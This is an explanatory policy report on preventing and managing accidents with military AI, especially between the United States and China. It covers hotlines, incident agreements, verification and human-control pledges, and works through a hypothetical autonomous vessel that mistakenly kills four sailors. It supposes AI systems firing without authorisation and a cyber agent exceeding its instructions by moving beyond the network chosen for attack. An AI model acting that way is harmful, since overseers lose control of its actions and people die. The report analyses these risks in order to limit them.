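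By February 2023, the United States and China had rules, regular meetings and, since 2008, a telephone link between their defence ministries. China had suspended some of the meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused and later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for talks. In November, after a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, China agreed to reopen military contacts.

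The Naval Institute article suggests several reasons why these arrangements have worked less well than the one with Moscow. Washington and Beijing disagree about which waters are open to foreign militaries. China claims more than economic rights in the zone that extends 200 nautical miles from its coast, where the 2001 collision happened. Each side also publishes videos of the other's behaviour, which makes it harder for an admiral to admit a mistake. The two defence ministries made these agreements, whereas the navy chiefs who signed the 1972 agreement acted for their national leaders. China's leadership has repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan.

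Rules against accidents are also less useful if the dangerous behaviour is deliberate. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in 2023 that he believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. This fits Trachtenberg's argument in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to change it. But the Soviet Union also wanted to change that order, and its officers still came to the annual meetings. The 1972 agreement could work as long as both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war.

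### Which conditions favour success

Lamberth and Scharre judge an agreement by whether states want it and whether they can make it work. States want limits more when a weapon has little military value and seems especially cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising. Limits work better when the rule is clear and practical to follow, states can check each other's compliance, and only a few states need to agree.

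Applying these conditions to several cases gives a rough picture:

| Conduct or weapon | Military value given up | Could a rival check without inspectors? | States needed at first | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous manoeuvres at sea, 1972 | Low | Yes | Two | Fewer incidents |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Low | Partly | Two | The ban has held, with a loophole |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Partly | Many | The ban has held |
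| Bombing of cities, 1939–40 | High | Yes | Two | Restraint collapsed |
| All nuclear weapons, 1946 | Very high | No | Two | No agreement |

Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain bombed only military targets, partly because each feared retaliation. This restraint began to collapse in August 1940, when German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the bombing campaign against London. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a rule is hard to maintain if states can easily break it by accident. AI-enabled weapons could make this worse, since a malfunction can cause a violation even when both governments are trying to keep the rule.

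They also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They think fear of such retaliation matters much more than whether an agreement is legally binding. The experience with China complicates that conclusion slightly, because the rank of the people who sign an agreement may affect whether a government keeps its channel open.

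### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) focuses on the problem of checking compliance. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to catch cheating, but what it sees may also help it win a war. Coe and Vaynman model this trade-off between transparency and security mathematically.

A simplified example shows how the model works. Suppose State B has promised State A not to build a certain weapon. A year of secret work costs B 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of producing the weapon, which would make B 60 units better off than having no deal. B's expected gain from cheating is therefore 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5 units. Keeping the deal is worth 20 units to B, which it loses if the weapon appears or if A catches the work in progress. If A's chance of catching unfinished work is *t*, B's expected loss from cheating is:

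20 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*)

This is at least 5 if *t* is about 17 per cent or more, which A might achieve with spies and satellites. If the weapon is worth 160 units, B's expected gain from cheating rises to 15, and A needs a 72 per cent chance of catching B. A may then need inspectors inside B's bases. If those inspectors would also learn how to attack the bases, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

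Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in several periods. In the 1920s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit land and air forces, partly because Britain did not want inspectors to see what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" of Soviet medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept the same inspections. The 1987 treaty on those missiles relied on less intrusive checks, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

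Refusing inspections can also look like guilt. Before the 2003 war, Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but it obstructed inspectors because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

The trade-off helps to explain why crises led to some agreements and not others. The hotline, the partial test ban and the Incidents at Sea Agreement all worked without inspectors on the other side's territory. The missile crisis did not bring about a ban on underground tests, which seemed to require such inspectors. A frightening event can make governments value an agreement more, but it does not reduce the threat that foreign inspectors pose.

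Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader or public unrest, can also make agreement more likely when it leaves the country's rival less sure what to expect. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

This can happen in two ways. States that have trusted each other informally may "hedge" by writing their understanding down and exchanging some information. States that were sure the other would cheat may now "risk" a deal, but only with strong monitoring. Suppose A thought there was a 90 per cent chance that B would cheat. If a change of government in B lowers that estimate to 60 per cent, A still expects cheating but may think a deal worth trying. Vaynman's example is the 1987 missile treaty. Soviet officials had noticed that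 President Reagan was in political trouble at home, while American officials were unsure whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

If Vaynman is right, rivals can reach agreement without a military crisis and without first becoming friends. But governments cannot easily plan around an upheaval in a rival's politics. The 1963 agreements also do not fit her theory neatly, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had been in power throughout the missile crisis. Preparation may matter more than the trigger. Matthijs Maas, who has studied what nuclear history implies for military AI, argues that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. In 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists worked out in Geneva how to detect nuclear tests, five years before their leaders signed the test ban.

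### Crises that left no treaty to study

The historical record may make crises look more useful than they are, because nobody would have negotiated a hotline in 1963 if the missile crisis of October 1962 had ended in nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during that crisis at between one in three and even. Suppose that, out of 100 severe crises, 20 end in catastrophe, 60 in agreement and 20 in neither. Historians who could study only the 80 that ended safely would find that 75 per cent led to agreement, when the true figure was 60 per cent.

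Another bias comes from starting with treaties and looking back for a cause. The Cold War had so many crises that a historian can usually find one before a given treaty. By a rough count, nine major crises occurred between 1948 and 1972, from the Berlin blockade to the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, or one every 2.8 years. Even if crises occurred at random and had no effect on treaties, about 40 per cent of treaties would have followed one within 18 months.

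A fairer test of whether crises lead to agreements would start with the crises and count how many did. The U-2 incident of 1960 and the Berlin crisis of 1961 would count against the theory, and so would the 2001 collision, at least for the first 13 years after it. The count would still miss crises that an early agreement prevented, because nobody can list, for example, the collisions that American and Soviet captains avoided after 1972 by following the rules.

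## What rules have been proposed and how they would work in an incident

Most rules that experts have proposed for military AI adapt older rules for ships, aircraft or missiles. Some would make a mistaken shot less likely, while others would help the attacked state recognise a mistake and give it a reason to wait before responding. The rules vary greatly in how much they would have helped the four sailors on State B's patrol boat.

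### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Writing for CNAS in 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972. Lauren Kahn has since argued for one too. The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. It could also require states to share information about deploying these craft in disputed areas, and give their militaries a way to discuss incidents.

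Horowitz and Scharre's other model is prize law, which European states developed mainly between the 15th and 19th centuries to govern how ships treated each other in wartime. A captain might be out of touch with his government for months, so the law specified in advance which ships he could attack, how he could use force and what he owed to their crews. An uncrewed vessel without a radio link also has to follow rules written in advance, but there is no captain aboard to notice when those rules make no sense.

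Rules about behaviour are easier to check than limits on software, because a country cannot read the code in a rival's vessel but can see whether the vessel keeps its distance and whether it shoots first. One possible rule is a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous vessel fires only if someone has fired at it. A country could announce this rule without waiting for an agreement. If every country followed it and sensors never made mistakes, no autonomous vessel would start a fight.

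The shoot-second rule would have saved the patrol boat if A's software had only classified it as threatening, but not if the software had mistaken a flare for a missile. Because the rule permits return fire, one such mistake could still start an exchange of fire between machines, unless the agreement also required a person to approve before a machine fires on another vessel.

Shugart points out that the 2014 memorandum between the United States and China on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships, as does a multinational code for unplanned naval encounters. Under the memorandum, commanders should not point lasers at people, but it has no guidance on blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link, either of which might cause the vessel to misidentify something. Neither document explains how to radio a ship with nobody aboard.

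Shugart suggests that Washington could declare on its own that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft, agree small amendments with Beijing, or negotiate new agreements. A declaration would be quickest, but China might distrust rules written by its rival. Small amendments seem the best place to start, because both navies already know the text.

An agreement of this kind might limit the damage, though it would not stop a state that wanted a fight. India and China had several agreements on their disputed border when their troops clashed there in 2020. Soldiers died, but Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides generally kept to a rule against using firearms.

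### Markings and distress signals

Uncrewed craft could use paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are. The patrol boat's captain would then have known that the vessel ahead might fire without an order, and could have kept away.

Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. Their signal is believable because the other pilot can see the missiles. A light meaning "this vessel fires by itself" could be a bluff, and A would have a motive for it because B might be less willing to harass such a vessel. Many machines also switch between modes, so a single marking could be out of date within minutes. The Patriot crew whose system shot down a friendly aircraft in April 2003 misjudged what that system would do, and a foreign captain would know far less. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be at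 least as dangerous as no signal.

Shugart proposes a different signal, which would tell the other side that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. The signal would work well for a vessel that loses its radio link and drifts towards a rival's coast. It would not have worked before the shot at the patrol boat, because A's operators did not know anything was wrong. A might also hesitate to announce that an expensive vessel was out of control, in case B captured it.

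### Areas closed to autonomous weapons

If A's vessel had not been allowed to carry weapons near the exercise, the sailors would have lived even if the software had made the same mistake. States could close some areas to autonomous military systems, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries both claim. Shugart prefers a milder rule that would allow uncrewed craft into certain types of area only if they were unarmed.

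Geographic limits on drones are hard to agree on because the most dangerous places are usually those whose ownership is disputed. If China agreed to keep its drones out of part of the South China Sea, other claimants could treat this as an admission that the area was not Chinese. If the United States agreed, it would be accepting a limit on the freedom of navigation that its patrols there are meant to defend. Shugart therefore expects neither country to accept permanent zones. Instead, either or both militaries could announce temporary ones when tension rises. This would avoid the legal problem, but the decision would have to be made when commanders least want to disarm. The other military would also need some way to tell whether a vessel was armed, which is hard if its missiles are inside a closed container.

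A ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft should be easier. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, proposes that China and the United States first promise not to deploy such craft in places like the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Other countries would join later, and a treaty might follow. Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, agrees with Shugart and CNAS on this. Washington and Beijing would give up little, since in 2021 CNAS knew of no state that deployed an uncrewed submarine, fighter or bomber with nuclear weapons. But a promise between the two countries would not bind Russia, which is developing the Poseidon nuclear torpedo.

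### Notice of tests and shared testing standards

The United States and Russia have long given each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, under a 1988 agreement. States could give similar notice of trials of armed autonomous vessels. Suppose A had warned B that it was trying out new software during the exercise, and B therefore put the probability of an accidental shot at 10 per cent instead of 2. In a crisis where B already put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, the shot would raise that estimate to 69 per cent instead of 92.

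But missile tests are rare and visible, whereas a navy might update its software every week. If A sent a notice for every update, B would soon stop reading the notices. A could also announce a trial as cover for an attack.

Shared testing standards would help before an incident, by reducing the number of mistakes. CNAS suggests several degrees of cooperation. Leaders could stress in public that testing matters, which might help officials who want more of it. Militaries could publish how they test without giving results for particular weapons, much as the United States describes its legal reviews of weapons but keeps the reviews private. They could also agree on common standards, or let civilian scientists work together on AI safety, as American and Soviet space agencies worked together on the Apollo-Soyuz mission in 1975.

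Better testing also makes a rival's weapons work better, so a state must decide whether it would rather face reliable or unreliable enemy machines. Reliable ones are probably safer for everybody in peacetime, but military planners preparing for war may prefer to face unreliable ones.

Better testing would also make each remaining accident look more deliberate to a rival. It would still be worthwhile because it prevents accidents, but states would need a way to explain the remaining ones even more.

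Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, wants to go further and have the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, the South China Morning Post reports. He concedes that a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. A moratorium could prevent some accidents altogether, but only if the scientists could find a threshold that both militaries recognised. Much of the relevant software is also already in use.

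### A hotline for AI incidents

Jiang also wants a dedicated US-Chinese military hotline for AI incidents. As AsiaOne describes it, a government whose AI had done something unexpected could use the line to explain that it was an accident, that nobody had authorised it, or that officials were still investigating. The last option matters most in the first few minutes, when it is often the only truthful answer. An officer who can only admit or deny an attack will probably deny it, and if the denial later proves false, the other side will be less likely to believe any further messages.

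Jiang suggests new links for extreme cases, such as an attack that paralyses power and communications. One is CATALINK, a design for a crisis line that should keep working when ordinary networks fail. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes a simpler first step: each government names emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that companies and universities have much of the knowledge about AI failures, but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. A contact point could bring that knowledge and authority together. OpenAI could also have used one to report the Medicare breach, instead of writing to an address for public tip-offs, but it would still have taken weeks to discover the breach.

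A hotline is useful only if someone with authority answers it. China ignored American calls during the 2023 balloon incident, and Carla Freeman points out that the Chinese hierarchy discourages junior officers from taking the initiative with Americans. An AI hotline would therefore need an agreement on what whoever answers may say and do without asking a superior.

Jiang would handle the aftermath with a procedure like the one ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses for air accidents. ICAO investigations aim to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame. If an airliner crashes in international waters, the country that registered it normally leads the inquiry, and countries whose citizens died can send an expert to examine the facts. Under that model, A would investigate its own vessel while an expert from B observed. B might find this hard to accept after a shooting,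 so a joint inquiry would be more credible. Either inquiry would be too slow for the crisis, since ICAO's rules allow 30 days even for a preliminary report.

### Cyberattacks, infrastructure and human control

In September 2026, Jiang and Melanie Sisson published paired proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

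Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. Xiao suggests that the two governments agree on which categories of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

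These rules address an agent that exceeds its instructions. A military that adopted them could not give an agent general permission to disrupt an enemy's networks and leave it to choose the targets. It would have to block the agent from nuclear systems, or make it stop and ask a person. But the agent could follow such a limit only if it could recognise a nuclear network. Jiang acknowledges that nuclear command is spread over many sites and includes civilian and dual-use systems, and asks both sides to explore how to tell them apart. The obvious way is for each country to give the other a list of systems to avoid, but the other country could use that list to choose targets. Hospitals and banks are easier to identify, but power stations supply military bases as well as civilians.

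An agent may also move beyond the network that a human chose to attack. Sisson's rule would need to require human approval for each new target, which militaries may find too slow.

Jiang asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because, he warns, without one both countries could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) records a similar complaint from experts. Four of the five major nuclear states had said that humans should control nuclear decisions, but they had not agreed on what this meant in practice.

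The Soviet Perimeter system shows how much the definition matters. An officer in a sealed bunker made the final decision to launch, so the system satisfies a rule that requires only that a person decide, but it would probably fail one that also required time to think and some information from outside the machine. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for governments to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards, and CNAS (2026) has urged Washington to move the subject to working-level expert talks. The two states might resist a strict definition because it would require them to reveal how they handle a warning of attack. A state that feared losing its second-strike capability might also want to keep the option of automatic retaliation.

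### Where the American and Chinese authors differ

In their September proposals, Sisson and Jiang agree that AI should not attack nuclear command on its own. Jiang's May policy brief goes further and asks both countries to consider promising not to attack the AI systems inside each other's nuclear command at all, whether by hacking them or by poisoning their data. An attack ordered by a president would break Jiang's rule but not Sisson's. Chinese experts think the United States would give up more under Jiang's version. Jiang writes that they worry about American plans to disable missiles before launch through cyber operations and jamming.

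The Chinese proposals also connect AI to wider disputes. Jiang's brief discusses the Starlink satellite network and American missile defence, and describes Beijing's view that certain countries' unilateralism, not technology itself, makes the world less safe. It reports that some Chinese experts see a promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a way to relieve time pressure on nuclear command. China has made that promise and the United States has not. Xiao advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. The American proposals are narrower and mostly concern what machines and their operators do. A narrow agreement is probably easier to reach. In 1962 and 1963, the hotline made progress only after Moscow stopped tying it to general disarmament.

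The United States and China also disagree about whether trust or checks should come first. According to Shugart, Americans usually see confidence-building measures as a way to create trust, whereas China tends to want trust before it accepts checks, because it thinks checks favour the stronger side. In the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, each team wrote its own glossary so that the other could understand what it meant; the American one is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Parallel glossaries let negotiators see a disagreement but do not settle it. Jiang's May brief likewise asked the governments only to exchange their definitions of human control, a more realistic first step than the shared definition he sought in September.

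In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao also welcomes Sisson's idea of ranking military uses of AI by risk as a way to begin.

### The patrol-boat incident with and without rules

Suppose A and B had combined several of these proposals before the exercise. Under their agreement, if a machine kills someone, the duty officer on the victim's side must immediately call their counterpart on the other side. The victim's side must then hold fire for 20 minutes unless another attack occurs. The officer who takes the call may stop every uncrewed vessel in the area without asking a superior. Stopped vessels show an agreed pattern of lights.

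| Minutes after the shot | Without rules | With rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A's vessel fires and kills four sailors | The same |
| 2 | A nearby B warship reports the attack | The same |
| 3 | B's fleet commander thinks a deliberate attack is about 92 per cent likely | The same, but standing orders say to hold fire |
| 4 | B calls A's defence ministry, where nobody knows about a shot | B's duty officer calls A's, who orders all uncrewed vessels in the area to stop |
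| 5 | B's warship sinks the vessel that fired | A's vessels stop and show the agreed lights |
| 6 | A crewed A warship reports an unprovoked attack | B's crews confirm that the vessels have stopped |
| 8 | The two warships fire at each other | A tells B that the shot is under investigation |
| 11 | A's commanders learn that their own vessel fired first | A's commanders confirm that nobody ordered the shot and send an accident notice |
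| 20 | A calls the first shot an accident, but both navies have now lost people | The hold ends, and B's leaders decide how to respond |

The column without rules shows a plausible bad outcome rather than a forecast, since governments have often held back after such events. The column with rules assumes that the line works and everyone follows the rules. Most of the improvement comes from the call in minute 4. Without rules, B learns from that call only that A's officials know nothing, whereas with rules A learns about its own vessel seven minutes earlier than it otherwise would, and the person who hears the news can act on it.

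B's admirals would object most to the 20-minute hold. Shugart explains that in naval missile warfare, the side that makes the first effective attack usually wins, and that Chinese doctrine stresses sudden attack. If A really were starting a war, the hold would give it time to prepare a larger strike. The exception for another attack gives B some protection, but it weakens the rule when several of A's vessels share the same fault. A second accidental shot in minute 3 would release B from its promise before anyone at A had picked up the phone.

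### What an accident notice is worth

At minute 11, B's leaders receive a message saying that the shot was an accident. How far it should reassure them can be estimated using the crisis in which B had put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. In 10,000 such exercises, B would see 1,800 deliberate shots and 160 accidental ones, so after the shot, and before the message arrives, B would put the chance of an attack at about 92 per cent.

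Suppose A sends an accident notice after 90 per cent of accidents, and in the rest either fails to find out in time or is too embarrassed to admit it. Suppose A also sends a false notice after 50 per cent of deliberate attacks, to delay B's response. B would then receive 144 honest notices and 900 false ones. After a notice, B's belief that the attack was deliberate falls only to 900 out of 1,044, or about 86 per cent, so a hotline that carries only assurances would do little to change B's mind.

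If the notice must include evidence that attackers could fake in only 5 per cent of attacks, B receives the same 144 honest notices but only 90 false ones. Its belief that the incident was an attack falls to 90 out of 234, or about 38 per cent, which makes an accident the more likely explanation. B's belief falls below one half only if attackers can fake the evidence less than 8 per cent of the time.

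| B's belief in an attack before the shot | After the shot | After a notice without evidence | After a notice with evidence | If a notice with evidence is expected but none arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 31% | 20% | 2% | 81% |
| 5% | 70% | 57% | 12% | 96% |
| 20% | 92% | 86% | 38% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 96% | 71% | Over 99% |

The last column shows a drawback of the rule. Once both sides expect evidence, a side that sends none looks guilty. In a calm year, B would think an attack about 31 per cent likely after a shot, but 81 per cent likely if the expected notice never came. A broken cable or a Chinese-style silence while leaders confer could therefore do more harm with the rule than without it. The agreement would need a backup communication line and a realistic deadline, and "under investigation" would have to count as an answer until that deadline passed.

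Even good evidence may not be enough if relations are very bad. If B already put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent, it would still put it at 71 per cent after receiving an honest notice with evidence. These numbers are again invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

### What the evidence could be and why states might refuse to share it

One kind of evidence is a log that nobody can alter without detection. Each vessel could record what its sensors detected, how its software labelled it and whether a person approved a shot. Every minute it would broadcast a hash, a short code calculated from the log that changes if anyone alters the log. B would learn nothing about the vessel from the hashes alone. After an accident, A would release the log for the few minutes around the shot, and B would calculate the hashes itself and compare them with those it had received. A match would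 prove that A had not edited the log since the shooting, but an attacker could still have fed the sensors false data to make the shot look like a mistake.

A could also let B's engineers examine the vessel. Under the 2014 US-Chinese memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military ships without explicit consent, but an incidents agreement could give that consent in advance for a vessel that had killed someone. A vessel is much harder to fake than a file, but recovering and examining it would take days, and B may already have sunk it.

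States have strong reasons to refuse both. A log of a mistaken shot would show B how far A's sensors can see and what makes the software fire. B could use this to disguise its own boats, or to provoke another shot when it wanted one. If every vessel in A's fleet runs the same software, the log would reveal a weakness in all of them during a crisis. A's lawyers might also object that handing over the log would be an admission of responsibility. A could limit the damage by giving the log to experts from a neutral country, who would tell B only whether it supported the claim of an accident. The two rivals would have to find experts they both trusted.

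Stopping the other vessels reveals much less. B's crews can see whether A's machines have halted, turned away or surfaced without access to A's software. An attacker would be reluctant to stop its vessels because it would lose surprise and leave them exposed. A navy that had made an honest mistake would be exposed too, so A's commanders might refuse to stop the vessels if they expected B to shoot anyway.

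## What governments have agreed so far

Most of these proposals have not been put into practice. As of December 2026, no agreement between great powers sets out what State A or State B should do after a machine fires by mistake. Several nuclear powers have made short statements about human control of nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have promised to set up two new ways to communicate with each other. Larger groups of states have adopted declarations on military AI, but at least one great power has stayed out of nearly all of them.

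### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024. According to the American account, which Lonergan quotes, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such statement the two countries had made together.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It still allows software to detect an apparent attack, estimate how likely it is to be real and draw up a president's options, because these steps come before the decision. It does not cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks on nuclear command, and it does not define human control. The two leaders signed nothing, and neither government can check the other's launch procedures. On other military uses of AI, they agreed only that countries should develop the technology prudently and responsibly.

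In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States had already committed themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes this promise much broader than the Biden-Xi statement, since a report of incoming missiles informs a decision. Using a warning system that interpreted radar data with nobody checking it would arguably break the three countries' promise, but would be consistent with the Biden-Xi statement.

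In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment. China made its narrower commitment six months later. Russia, where Perimeter was built, has not made one.

In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Other countries gain little from this, because they cannot enforce it and a later Congress could change it.

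Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) that the nuclear states have so far failed to hold sustained talks on how each would apply the principle of human control.

### The September 2026 summit

The current US-Chinese talks on AI began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A few days later a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, initially described a fairly narrow aim, a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious, believing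 Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to a briefing by China's commerce ministry reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results.

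In the Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As Lonergan quotes it, the wording is almost the same, except that the dialogue and the channel concern "Super Intelligence", or SI, and the next exchange would occur "by" November.

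*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the difference may be harmless. But most researchers use it for a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude the software on State A's vessel. An officer deciding whether to use the channel should not have to wonder which meaning applies.

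Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build, and Lonergan notes that they have no means of enforcement or verification.

### What the incident channel covers

Bessent said more about the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the Treasury's text, adds that these would be incidents involving a nation's own "models".

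Nobody has publicly defined a serious incident. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

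The governments also have not said whether the channel covers military systems. Several signs suggest that its designers mainly had other systems in mind. The Treasury leads the talks for the United States, and China's commerce ministry places them under the trade negotiations. Bessent's references to models and to testing before release also fit AI companies better than armed forces. However, Lonergan says that American officials first proposed the dialogue as a way to report AI-related national security incidents, and neither government's text excludes weapons.

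An incident like the Medicare breach, but in a Chinese government network, would probably qualify. The shot at the patrol boat is much less likely to qualify. If Treasury officials answered the line on the American side, they would first have to find someone at the Pentagon who knew what the vessel had done.

It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. By 17 November the two governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen two days later, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But there appears to be no public record of a separate session, and neither government has announced that the channel is open.

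### Military crisis communications

The two militaries are working on a separate agreement that would be more useful after a shot is fired at sea. According to the Chinese text from September, they will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This promise appears in a closing paragraph, along with the search for the remains of missing American servicemen, and not among the eight numbered results. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also attributes the promise to the Chinese foreign ministry and calls the ministry's one-page statement light on details.

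US and Chinese officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two leading participants were Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry said they discussed avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither account mentions AI or the signing of the memorandum.

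Carras and Wang are senior enough to draft an agreement, but they are too junior to guarantee that China will take a call in a crisis. China refused to take one during the 2023 balloon incident. It is unclear from the public statements whether the memorandum will change who may answer a call or what they may say.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

The broadest US-Chinese promise on military AI is also the least certain. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise from the same interview, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that no "major military operation" should begin without human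 involvement.

The version about "any military decisions" would forbid State A's vessel from firing by itself. It would also forbid the automatic missile defences that warships have carried for decades, so it is hard to believe that either navy accepted it. The version about major operations would not restrict the vessel, because one shot at a patrol boat is not a major operation. Even if it were, State A could argue that a human was involved when an officer sent the vessel to sea.

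China has not confirmed either version. In the official Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report also mentions a plan of action for the overall relationship, but no agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until one of them publishes a text, it is safest to treat the understanding as an American description of a conversation. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

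### Declarations on military AI

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. States that endorse it say they will test their systems rigorously, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain and France but not China or Russia.

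The first version of the declaration also called for human control over nuclear decisions. The revised version dropped that passage, although the United States, Britain and France had made the same promise a year earlier. The declaration has no legal force, and states judge for themselves whether they comply. If State A had followed the declaration, its vessel would have been better tested and had a working off switch, but A's officers would still have needed to know something was wrong before using the switch.

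The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each has produced a non-binding document:

| Summit | States that endorsed the document | United States | China | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | No |

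The Hague document was mostly a call for more discussion, which made it easy to sign. The Seoul document was more specific and included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it. The A Coruña document set out principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The Dutch defence minister said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they want responsible limits but fear that a rival will not accept the same ones.

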